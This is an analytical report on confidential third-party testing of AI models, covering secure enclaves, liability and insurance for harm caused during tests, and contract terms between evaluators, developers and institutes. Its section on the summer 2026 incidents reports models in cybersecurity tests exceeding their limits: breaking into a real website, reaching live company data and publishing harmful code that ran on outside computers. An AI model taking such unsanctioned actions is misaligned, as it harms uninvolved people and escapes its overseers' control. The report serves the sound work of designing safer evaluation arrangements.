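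In 2024 OpenMined ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK institute to see whether each side could keep its material hidden from the other. The trial used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory so that even the cloud company running the machine cannot read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software running in the enclave, which each side can check against the software it agreed to before sending any data.

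The trial involved no real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its own models, and the institute used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of its confidential tests.

Each side kept its material on its own server, along with a fake version that the other side could inspect. A researcher used the fake versions to write the evaluation code, then submitted the real code with rules on what could go in, what could come out and when it could run. Both sides had to review and approve the code. The model and the questions then travelled over encrypted connections to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, which ran the code, sent the results only to the researcher who started the job, and shut down.

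Anthropic could read the institute's code but not its questions. The institute could see the model's architecture but not its weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and questions were in place. OpenMined's own report says it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the computation with everyone on a call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the data, run the code and return the results. Neither figure is much use for planning a real project, because the test used five questions on a small public model and gave the reviewers little to argue about.

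Beers and Toner thought the basic research problems were solved but the largest models would need significant engineering. Those models run on many chips, and the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model's design. *Attestable Audits* (2025) noted that enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips did not then support several chips working together. It also cited successful attacks on enclave hardware, so an enclave reduces the need for trust but does not remove it.

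### A test with real secrets

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a proprietary model in which both sides had real secrets to protect (Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from the industry group MLCommons that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute separately ran its own private prompts on the model. Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

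The new system also lets each side hide parts of its code. Software checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The hypothetical firm could use this to hide its scoring rules from the developer, who would have seen them under the 2024 method.

Google's code did not fully meet this standard because some of it was proprietary. Replacing that code would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to check everything. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the enclave, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these problems in their 2026 paper. The test ran on a single H100 chip, and the largest models would need a cluster, but the researchers say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements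 and code review rather than computing power.

CAISI's March 2026 partnership with OpenMined has produced no public results so far. NIST said the research would inform voluntary standards and best practices, and gave AI's effect on workers' productivity as an example of what to measure. The first results may therefore not involve unreleased models.

### Four arrangements for the invented firm

| Arrangement | Firm's secrets exposed to the developer | Developer's secrets exposed to the firm | Terms the firm still needs |
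|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access through an API | Every task the firm sends, but not the program | The model's answers | No training on the tasks or copying of them; a deletion date; a limit on which staff can read them |
| Developer runs the tests | The program, tasks and scoring rules | Only what the developer reports | No reverse engineering; deletion afterwards; full logs; confirmation of the model version |
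| On-site work | Whatever the firm loads onto the developer's machines | Potentially internal documents and systems as well as answers | No inspection of the firm's devices; removal of the tool at the end; clear limits on what staff may reuse |
| Secure enclave | The code it shows for review and any agreed results | The agreed results, and possibly the architecture | Who receives which results; secrecy for reviewed code; who pays for the enclave and may shut it down; what happens if someone finds a flaw in it |

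Remote access suits the original program well, because the firm can run it on its own servers, but it is riskier for the tasks, which must be sent to the model. Isaac and colleagues say that contracts and promises not to log prompts have long kept outside tests confidential, but an evaluator cannot easily confirm that the developer complies. The firm could send 100 of its 500 tasks and keep the rest for later models. It could also put a unique phrase in each task and later check whether a new model can complete the phrase. If the model can, the task has probably leaked, but a model that can't may still have trained on it.

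Letting the developer run the tests exposes the most about the firm's tool, so the firm should do this mainly with tasks it plans to retire. It can send a compiled program instead of source code, which makes the detection method harder to copy but not impossible.

The firm may have to work on site if the alert module has to connect to the developer's internal logs. Its engineers could bring the program on their own laptops, but the developer may not allow this. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could ban wireless connections from outside devices, require escorts and keep sensitive documents in a reading room. These measures protect the developer, so the firm has to negotiate protections for its own tool. It should also expect stricter limits on reuse, because its staff will learn more about the developer than they would through an API.

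An enclave protects the 500 old tasks best, but using one does not determine who may reuse the 200 new ones. The firm's engineers cannot write the new tasks if only scores leave the enclave, because they never see how the model failed. If full transcripts leave it, the engineers learn the developer's secrets and the usual restrictions apply. A monitoring program is also harder to test in an enclave than a set of questions. Both OpenMined projects sent prompts to a model and collected its answers, whereas the firm's program monitors a model while it works, perhaps for hours and with access to other software.

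For a large unreleased model, the firm will probably have to combine these arrangements. It could run most of its tests remotely, go on site only to connect the alert module, and save its most valuable tasks until an enclave can hold the model.

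## Who pays when testing causes harm

Enclaves, escorts and remote access make accidents less likely. When one does happen, who pays depends largely on the kind of loss, because each kind has different victims, some of whom have not signed any of the contracts.

### Four kinds of loss

| Loss | Who could sue the firm | Who else could face a claim |
|---|---|---|
| A leak of the developer's secrets | The developer; the institute, if it has to compensate the developer | The institute, under its access agreement |
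| Damage to an outsider during a test | The outsider; then the developer or institute, to recover what they paid | The developer and perhaps the institute |
| A wrong finding that someone relied on | Whoever ordered the test; sometimes others who relied on it | The developer, if it repeated the finding to customers or investors |
| A claim that the tool infringes someone's rights | The owner of the rights; customers who had to stop using the tool | Anyone who ran the tool, including the developer |

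The lack of a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) matters most after a leak. Suppose a thief copies the developer's transcripts from the testing firm's server. With an NDA, the developer only has to show that the firm broke its promise to protect them. Without one, the developer would probably have to rely on trade secret law, which is poorly suited to claims against a firm that was merely careless.

Thieves may want account credits as well as secrets. In March 2026 attackers stole an account key from METR and used $600,000 worth of a developer's credits, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. METR had received the credits for free, so it owed nothing. A firm with an ordinary paid account might have had to pay, since customers are usually responsible for all activity on their accounts.

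An outsider harmed by a test would most obviously sue for negligence, but many US courts will not award damages for purely financial losses to someone who had no contract with the defendant and suffered no injury or property damage. Victims can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, but only over intentional access. A firm that sincerely believed its test was sealed off could argue that it did not intend to access anyone else's systems.

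In California, a firm whose testing causes harm cannot argue in defence that the AI acted autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system that caused the harm. The security company ImmuniWeb notes that it is still unsettled which party in a chain of testers and developers would be responsible. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer at the company, warns on its site that a business using an AI testing tool will be "fully liable" and has little chance of recovering its losses from the AI vendor. He is probably right that disclaimers would block many claims against the vendor, but "fully" seems too strong, since courts can divide a loss among several careless parties.

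If the hypothetical firm misses a flaw, a hospital may rely on an unsafe model, and if it reports a flaw that does not exist, the developer may delay a profitable launch. The client can sue under its contract, but others usually have to show the firm knew that they, or a small group like them, would rely on the report. Charnock and colleagues point out that Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Investors and insurers will want to use the results, so the group relying on such reports may be growing.

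A firm working for the US government has some protection against infringement claims, because the rights owner normally cannot sue a contractor over use that the government authorised. But if the contract includes an indemnity, the government may require the firm to reimburse whatever it pays the owner.

### The testing incidents of summer 2026

On 4 August OpenAI (2026) described incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two outside partners, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the private security company Irregular. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. Irregular's tests should have had no internet access but did because of a set-up mistake. In both cases the models were running with reduced safeguards.

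According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, contacted the affected parties, and worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the models had left there.

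AISI also acknowledged that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It had not told the models how they could use the internet, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. This admission helps other testers, but a claimant's lawyer could also quote it against AISI.

Irregular's tests caused more concrete harm. OpenAI reported that its model broke into a real website that happened to share a name with the fictional target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of the four Claude break-ins, each at a different organisation. Anthropic found them in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. In the most serious case, Claude reached several hundred rows of live data in a company's database. In another, Claude published harmful code that ran on 15 outside computers.

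The incidents also involved Meta and Google models. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four developers in late July, but they disclosed the incidents separately, with Google the last to do so.

According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, "human oversight" led to the choice of a company name that matched a real domain, and such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the company's advanced simulations. The company says it made sure affected parties were notified and is still working "to address any impact".

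None of these accounts covers who paid. Anthropic wrote that it was working with two of the three organisations "to remediate", which could mean technical help, money or both, and that it was still trying to reach the third. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer when asked whether any victims were considering legal action. Most likely each organisation paid for its own investigation, and the victims bore their own costs unless someone settled privately.

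In *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)*, an alert on the legal news site Mondaq, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests that breach of contract may be the most immediate claim when a model violates a platform's terms. GitHub confirmed such a violation in AISI's case. Other legal issues the alert lists include anti-hacking laws, deception of real people, and harm that spreads through software supply chains.

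Anthropic attributed the internet access to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. If the contract had made one company responsible for checking the connection before each run, it would be much easier to say who was at fault. Anthropic also wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but this describes how its engineers review failures and is not an admission of liability.

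Irregular says that all the developers' disclosures concern one underlying issue. This could affect an insurance claim, because many policies set a deductible and a maximum payment for each event. If an insurer treats four developers' incidents as a single event, the tester pays one deductible, but the insurer may pay no more than the maximum for one event.

A firm may also be unable to prove that the developer was at fault if it cannot get the developer's logs. Irregular recommends agreeing in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access, monitoring, stop conditions and incident notices with outside testers. These will probably become contract terms, and a firm that breaks one could owe damages.

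### Indemnities, caps and exclusions

The party that gives an indemnity must often hire lawyers to defend the other party against a claim and pay any settlement or judgment. In return, it usually gets prompt notice of the claim and control of the defence. The invented firm should insist on approving any settlement that admits fault on its behalf, because an admission could drive away other customers.

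A liability cap is the most that one party can owe another under a contract, and it often equals the fees. Contracts commonly exclude breaches of confidentiality, infringement, indemnities and gross negligence from the cap. With those exceptions, the cap would not apply to a leak, an infringement claim, or damage to an outsider if the firm had given an indemnity for it. It might then protect the firm only against a claim over a wrong finding. A common compromise is a separate, higher cap on the excluded losses, perhaps two or three times the fees.

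Many contracts also exclude indirect loss, such as lost profits or damage to reputation. If a leak shows a rival how the developer trained its model, nearly all of the developer's loss could be future sales, so the developer will probably want an exception for leaks. The contract should state whether money paid to an injured outsider counts as a direct loss, because lawyers can argue about this at length.

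An insurance clause requires a party to carry a certain amount of coverage so that it can pay what it might owe. None of these clauses limits what someone outside the contract can claim.

The defence clause on marked data, 252.227-7025, is unusually harsh. The contractor must indemnify the government, with no cap, against every claim and legal fee arising from misuse of the data, including misuse by anyone the contractor gave it to. If a freelancer leaks a marked manual, the hypothetical firm pays, and the freelancer probably cannot afford to reimburse it.

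The liability terms in NIST's 2023 consortium template (clauses 7.2 and 7.8) require the member to indemnify the government. Indemnities in federal cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) commonly cover claims arising from the partner's own use of the research. If a member firm sold a product based on consortium work and a customer sued NIST over it, the firm could have to cover NIST's loss. The firm should ask to exclude losses caused by NIST's staff. It may be better protected if NIST buys its work as a commercial service, because the standard federal terms for commercial purchases exempt contractors from consequential damages for defects in work the government has accepted.

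Developers' public terms give testers little protection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise to indemnify certain paying customers, but mainly against claims that the service or its outputs infringe intellectual property. They do not promise to pay if a model damages an outsider's computers during a test. OpenAI's service terms have excluded early-access products from its indemnities, and its indemnity for outputs has not applied when the customer disabled safety features. Google Cloud has a similar exception. A firm testing an unreleased model without safeguards would probably lose the indemnity on both grounds.

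Under the same public terms, the customer must indemnify the developer for some claims, such as those arising from use that breaches the agreement. Liability is generally capped at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A tester with free access has paid nothing, so under that cap it could recover nothing from the developer.

### Why US agencies rarely give indemnities

The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids US officials to commit more money than Congress has provided, and knowingly and wilfully breaking it is a crime. An open-ended indemnity could commit an agency to more than its whole budget. FAR clause 52.232-39 makes indemnities in licences and terms of service unenforceable against the government if they would violate the Act. If the licence for the invented firm's program requires customers to indemnify the firm, the firm cannot enforce that requirement against NIST.

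An agency can sometimes promise to pay up to a fixed maximum if it has the money and sets it aside. Cost-reimbursement contracts, under which the government pays the contractor's allowable costs, also offer limited cover. Their standard insurance clause lets the firm recover certain uninsured payments to outsiders for death, injury or property damage, even if the firm was negligent. But the government pays only if it has funds available when the claim arises, and a court might not treat corrupted data as damaged property. The invented firm would not have this protection if its $2 million contract had a fixed price.

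The US government can be liable to outsiders for its employees' negligence, so someone harmed by a test that CAISI's staff ran might have a claim against it. It is generally not liable for its contractors' negligence, so if the firm ran the test, the victim would normally sue the firm. Contractors have some immunity when they do exactly what the government validly told them to do, but this would not normally cover a mistake in setting up a network.

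Public Law 85-804 is the main exception to the ban on open-ended promises. It lets certain agencies, including the Commerce Department, indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks" when this would help national defence. Agencies have used it for risks such as those from nuclear material and missiles. A senior official must approve the indemnity. It covers only losses beyond the contractor's insurance and excludes losses caused by wilful misconduct by the contractor's senior managers. The firm could argue that a model with strong hacking skills and no safeguards is unusually hazardous. The incidents of summer 2026 strengthen that argument, and evidence that insurers refuse to cover the risk would strengthen it further.

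The SAFETY Act of 2002 fits AI testing less well because it covers claims arising from terrorist attacks, and an accidental intrusion during a model test is not terrorism. The Act lets the Department of Homeland Security approve anti-terrorism technologies, and the department has approved some products that use AI, such as weapon detectors. Approval limits the seller's liability for those claims, usually to the amount of insurance the department requires, but does not make the government pay.

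There is no public example of either law covering a test of a frontier model, though an agency could have kept an indemnity secret.

### The British position

English law also puts the loss on people and companies. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, takes the view that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot itself be liable. Since AISI is part of a government department, someone injured by its negligence could sue the Crown much as they would sue a private employer.

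British departments have more freedom than US agencies to give indemnities, but they need Treasury approval for unusual ones and normally report large ones to Parliament. Suppliers should also check the liability cap. Under the usual Core Terms for government purchasing systems, it has been £5 million or 150% of the yearly charges, whichever is greater, unless the order sets another figure. A £5 million cap would be several times the invented firm's fee.

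The law may change. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. According to Martin's *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (2026), the government promised in the October budget to consult next year on who should be liable for such breaches. The government has not yet said whether any change would affect testers.

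### A $5 million loss under three contracts

Suppose the invented firm sets up a test incorrectly, and the model damages an outsider's business. The loss is $5 million, and the firm has $2 million of insurance. Assume the policy applies, the outsider can recover the full amount from either the firm or the developer, and there are no legal costs. The table shows what the firm would pay from its own money under three possible contracts with the developer.

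| Contract | If the outsider collects from the developer | If the outsider collects from the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Uncapped indemnity by the firm | $3 million | $3 million |
| Mutual cap at the $2 million fee | Nothing | $3 million |
| Developer indemnity, test within authorised limits | Nothing | Nothing |
| Developer indemnity, test outside those limits | $3 million | $3 million |

Under the uncapped indemnity, the firm owes the whole $5 million, of which its insurer pays $2 million. The remaining $3 million is more than the firm's fee and could bankrupt the firm. If the developer caused the accident and the indemnity covered it anyway, the firm might have to pay all $5 million, because many policies exclude liability that the policyholder took on only by signing a contract.

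The mutual cap works well if the outsider sues the developer. The developer pays $5 million and recovers $2 million from the firm, whose insurer covers it. But the cap does not bind the outsider, who could just as easily sue the firm. The firm would then pay $3 million itself, unless a court finds that the developer shares the blame. In that case the firm could recover part of the loss from the developer, but the cap protects both sides and limits the recovery to $2 million, so the firm would still lose at least $1 million.

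The developer's indemnity protects the firm best, provided that it covers ordinary mistakes and the test stayed within authorised limits. The last row assumes that a test outside those limits breaches the contract and that no cap applies. Those limits depend on how the contract defines "authorised testing". Irregular, for example, was running tests for its customers, but nobody had authorised the models to attack real websites. The indemnity could cover an incident like that if "authorised testing" means the tests the parties agreed to run, but not if it means only actions against approved targets.

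A cap in the firm's contract with the institute would not change any of these figures, because the developer is not a party to that contract. If the firm has no direct agreement with the developer, the developer's claims under trade secret law are also uncapped.

Under some insurance policies, legal fees count towards the limit, so a firm with $2 million of cover that spends $600,000 defending itself has only $1.4 million of cover left to pay the victim.

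### Whether insurers exclude AI

Some insurance policies now exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for other kinds of business policy, including professional liability. Since these exclusions are optional, two firms doing the same work can have very different cover.

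Brundage and colleagues urge governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude AI risks. They also recommend that government buyers require frontier developers to hold explicit AI cover, in either a special or a general policy. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in that market, but the recommendation makes sense because a firm whose policy never mentions AI finds out only after an accident whether it is insured.

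The invented firm's monitor may use a language model to read transcripts, so a broad AI exclusion could apply even to an error unrelated to the developer's model. General liability policies often exclude professional mistakes and damage to data as well. The firm probably needs professional liability and cyber cover, and it should tell the insurer in writing that it makes AI models attempt cyberattacks. Otherwise the insurer could refuse a claim by arguing that the firm hid the risk. Some insurers sell special AI policies, but one may cost a small firm a large share of its fee.

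### Safe harbours and the liability gap

An indemnity pays for losses after a claim, whereas a safe harbour is meant to prevent the developer from making one. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes two kinds of safe harbour, based on a review of seven AI developers. A legal safe harbour covers good-faith research that follows established practices for disclosing vulnerabilities, while a technical one protects vetted researchers from account suspensions and similar restrictions. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protections.

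The technical kind may matter more from day to day. If the invented firm runs its 500 old tasks on a released model, automated systems could wrongly flag it as an attacker and suspend its account before it finishes, even if no one takes it to court.

None of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection. Meta, for example, kept "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. By February 2025, after seeing an early draft of the group's paper, OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, to academic safety research. Anthropic had started paying rewards for certain jailbreaks. Cohere allowed stress testing but made no explicit legal promise. More recent protection seems to come mainly through individual agreements, such as the terms-of-service waiver that CAISI gets from developers. Charnock and colleagues recommend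 agreeing on legal protections before an evaluator starts work inside a developer's offices.

A developer's promise not to sue testers doesn't stop victims from seeking compensation, because a developer can give up only its own claims. The owner of the website that OpenAI's model broke into could still sue Irregular, whatever Irregular and OpenAI had agreed. A law that protected testers from everyone's claims is much more open to the objection that victims would go uncompensated. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for "targeted" safe harbours that avoid a "liability gap" and apply only to auditors who follow established best practices.

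A victim can fail to be paid in full even without a safe harbour. In the invented example, the outsider is owed $5 million, and a firm with $2 million of insurance might not have the other $3 million. Letting the developer sue the firm as well would make this worse, because the developer and the victim would be competing for the same money. More insurance, or an indemnity from the developer, would help the victim more.

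The worry about careless testers is harder to answer. A firm that never pays for its mistakes has less reason to check its network before each run. Klyman and colleagues reply that researchers would lose protection if they broke the law or failed to take reasonable steps towards responsible disclosure. But a tester can disclose a flaw responsibly and still have accidentally let a model onto the internet, so these conditions do not address the kind of carelessness seen in 2026.

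Requiring best practice comes closer, but little of that practice is settled yet. AISI says that allowing internet access and switching off safety filters were common choices in frontier testing, so a firm could have followed common practice and still caused one of the incidents. Irregular was still planning its paper on best practices after they happened.

Until such standards exist, the contract can list specific duties, such as testing the network connection before every run, watching the model live and stopping at the first sign of a real target. The developer would give up its claims against the firm for losses above the firm's insurance if they resulted from ordinary mistakes, but not if they resulted from a breach of those duties. In the invented example, the firm's insurer would pay the first $2 million and the developer the other $3 million. If the firm had skipped the network check,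 it would owe the $3 million itself. The developer should still have to pay whatever the firm could not, so that the victim doesn't bear the cost of the firm's carelessness.

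## Drafting one set of terms for all three parties

Like a liability cap, publication and reuse rights in the invented firm's contract with the institute don't bind the developer. In each negotiation, the parties mostly protect their own interests. The developer's lawyers ask the institute for secrecy, and the institute's lawyers ask the firm for data rights. Only the firm cares about its right to sell the alert module, so both contracts can easily omit that right.

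### Joining the contracts together

The most direct solution is one agreement that all three parties sign. If the institute requires the firm to deliver transcripts that the developer wants to keep secret, the agreement can state which duty takes priority.

In the United States, the joint agreement should probably supplement the $2 million contract rather than replace it, because procurement rules require some of that contract's clauses. The two documents then have to be consistent. For example, a promise in the joint agreement to keep the 200 new tasks secret gives little protection if the contract's data clause still lets NIST publish them.

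Three-way negotiations are slow, and an institute that hires ten firms to test five developers' models could face 50 of them. It could cut that to five by negotiating one set of evaluator terms with each developer and attaching it to the access agreement. The developer would promise to honour those terms for any firm the institute approves. Each firm would then sign a joinder, a short document that makes it a party to the terms, for each developer whose models it tests.

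A joinder also helps the developer, because after a leak it could sue the firm for breach of contract instead of relying on trade secret law. This is probably the institute's best argument for getting a developer to agree.

A weaker option is to let the firm enforce certain promises in the agreement between the developer and the institute. English law has allowed this since 1999. US courts are reluctant to find that third parties can enforce government contracts, so a firm working for NIST should ask for a joinder that makes it a party to the agreement.

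Public descriptions of CAISI's arrangements do not show whether it uses either method. Its agreements with developers and toolmakers are not public and could already contain matching terms. In one well-described test, CAISI did not need a third contract because its own experts did the work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with an attack on the agent itself, which worked about half the time. A private firm should ask the institute whether its agreement with the developer covers outside evaluators, and whether the firm can enforce any of it.

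### A term sheet for the invented example

The table is a starting point for a three-party agreement in the invented example, where the institute is NIST, the firm has $2 million of insurance, and the government's licence in new material applies throughout.

| Term | Firm's opening request | Workable compromise | Decline the work if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-existing tool | Firm owns the program and the 500 tasks, listed by version and file hash. Nobody may copy them or train on them | Same, but the developer may log prompts for security if it deletes them within 90 days | Another party claims ownership, or the developer will not rule out training on the tasks |
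| Improvements | Firm owns the alert module and may sell it at once | Firm owns it. A reviewer has 15 working days to identify the developer's secrets in the code, and the firm removes them | The developer owns the module, or can block its sale without identifying a secret |
| New test tasks | Firm owns the 200 tasks and may reuse them after 90 days | Firm owns them and may use them in-house at once. Commercial use starts when the developer fixes the failure or after 12 months, with longer for dangerous ones | The ban on reuse is permanent and the fee does not cover writing replacements |
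| Model outputs | Firm keeps all transcripts | Firm keeps transcripts on a secure server until it publishes, then keeps only scores and its own notes | Firm must delete its evidence before it can finish the report |
| Publication | One week's notice to the developer | 30 days' review. The developer may remove listed kinds of secret, and the firm may say whether this affects its conclusions | The developer can block the report indefinitely and forbid the firm to say so |
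| Onward sharing | Firm may warn any affected developer or institute | Firm may tell NIST at once, and other developers after a fix or 90 days, without identifying details | Firm may not tell any government body about a grave danger |
| Liability | Developer covers all outsiders' claims from the test | Firm's insurer pays the first $2 million. The developer pays the rest, unless the firm breached a listed duty such as checking the network | Firm must give an uncapped indemnity, or accept a risk that its insurer excludes |
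| After termination | All the firm's rights continue | Ownership, reuse, publication and liability terms continue, and the firm may finish its report. Secrecy ends after two years, except for listed trade secrets | The firm's duties continue but its rights end |

NIST would have to make its own concessions in the funding contract. The most useful are to give the firm advance permission to claim copyright, through Alternate IV of the general data clause, and to promise not to publish the text of the 200 tasks. NIST probably cannot offer an open-ended indemnity.

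The firm should treat the first row as fixed, since losing the original program could mean losing its whole business. The second row is partly a matter of price. Suppose the firm expects to make a $1.5 million profit selling the improved program to the second developer, but only $900,000 selling the old version. Losing the module would cost it $600,000. A developer that insists on owning the module could pay at least that much, and more if the firm hopes to sell to other customers. If the firm needs something to trade, it should offer a longer restriction on the 200 tasks, which will lose value anyway as models change.

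The firm should tell both the developer and the institute about the planned sale before it signs. If the developer hears about the sale later, it may suspect that the firm is selling the developer's secrets, even if the reviewer found none in the code.

### What the existing proposals leave out

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI models, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for assessments. SecureBio, which tests models for biosecurity risks and helped to write the standard, says it complies by asking for versions of a model without safety filters, choosing its own methods, controlling what its reports say and refusing funding that depends on the results. Developers may identify confidential business information for redaction, but they may not conceal poor performance or unfavourable findings.

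That covers the publication row of the term sheet well. The parts of AEF-1 that SecureBio highlights do not deal with who owns an evaluator's tool or whether it can be reused commercially, though SecureBio presents them only as key examples. SecureBio protects its own tests through additional practices, which it lists separately from the standard. It bars firms from training on any part of its evaluations, keeps some tasks entirely private, withholds scoring information, and reports only summary results so that developers cannot optimise for particular tasks. The invented firm could copy most of these rules for its 500 tasks.

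The forum has also set minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess. Their pay must not depend on the outcome.

In September 2026 Charnock and colleagues recommended agreeing in advance on terms for access, security and information handling, independence, and legal protections. Their list omits ownership of the evaluator's tool and commercial reuse. Some of their security suggestions could make it harder for a firm to keep its improvements, such as having evaluators work on devices the developer manages, limiting copies taken off site, and setting rules for deleting notes. If the invented firm's engineers wrote the alert module on such a laptop, the firm could own the code and have no copy of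 it. Its contract needs an exit procedure that lets it take a copy of the module after the 15-day review.

The eight design principles in Brundage and colleagues' auditing proposal also don't cover who owns the auditor's tool. They include protection for intellectual property, but as part of the arrangements for access to the developer's information. The most relevant safeguard is standardised terms of engagement, meant to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Under the principles, auditors should also disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving between industry and auditing.

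All these proposals are mainly about producing a report that the public can trust, so they understandably overlook product sales. But their independence rules could cause problems for a firm that wins the reuse rights in the term sheet, because selling the improved program to the second developer creates a commercial tie. The forum's condition would not obviously stop the firm from assessing the first developer, but it could stop the firm from later assessing the second. The firm may have to choose between being an assessor and being a supplier for each developer.

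### Who can insist on terms

Developers have most of the bargaining power because they can usually refuse access to their models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" in which outside evaluators work without uniform rules.

Developers are also drafting rules. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September, one of which is that the developer should have time to fix findings before publication. That is a reasonable request, and the term sheet allows for it, but a small firm may find it hard to negotiate different terms once a developer has published its own.

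The best recent evidence comes from agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which study or test AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols on matters such as disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The individual terms still vary a good deal, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for being able to dictate different terms to each assessor.

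Transluce may use some of its own tools and tests during its six weeks at OpenAI, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under that restriction, the invented firm could never publish its findings if the developer decided not to release the model.

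Apollo got a better redaction clause. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. These terms appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the assessors' announcements.

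Goodfire is the closest real case to the invented firm. It will use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its results. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. The published descriptions he quotes do not cover the most important question here, which is who owns any improvements Goodfire makes to its platform during this work.

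Goodfire may have had more leverage than most firms. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. A developer that badly wants a tool has a reason to accept the owner's terms. The invented firm may have less leverage because it has only one monitoring program and probably several competitors.

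Reputation alone does not seem to be enough. METR is one of the best-known evaluators, and in spring 2026 four developers let it publish a joint risk report without their approval. But METR (2026) disclosed that in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's November assessment was narrower in scope than METR had proposed. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who recently left OpenAI, has described outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, even though OpenAI's chief executive had already promised them employee-like access.

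Evaluators have been more successful at getting permission to describe the restrictions they work under. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI declined, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement on this point an essential part of the pilot. The invented firm should ask for the same right early. Granting it does a developer little harm unless the restrictions are embarrassing, which is when the firm most needs to be able to describe them.

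Political pressure also helps evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports OpenAI's statement that the November assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. The accord gives a developer a reason to hire an evaluator, but a firm that asks for too much can still lose the work to a rival.

The institute is in a stronger bargaining position than any one firm. It has government expertise that developers value, deals with several of them, and can offer them all the same evaluator terms. Its parent department also forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June, so developers may feel some pressure to cooperate. But CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary, its budget is small, and it might not want to risk losing access to a model over one contractor's right to sell a product.

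### Leverage from Illinois and the EU

Section 10(d) of Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit ..." with that section. Section 10(a)(5) requires them to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Charnock and colleagues quote both provisions and treat the bill as a regulatory requirement. Before relying on the bill, a firm should check whether it is in force and when the first audit is due, since a distant deadline gives the firm little leverage now.

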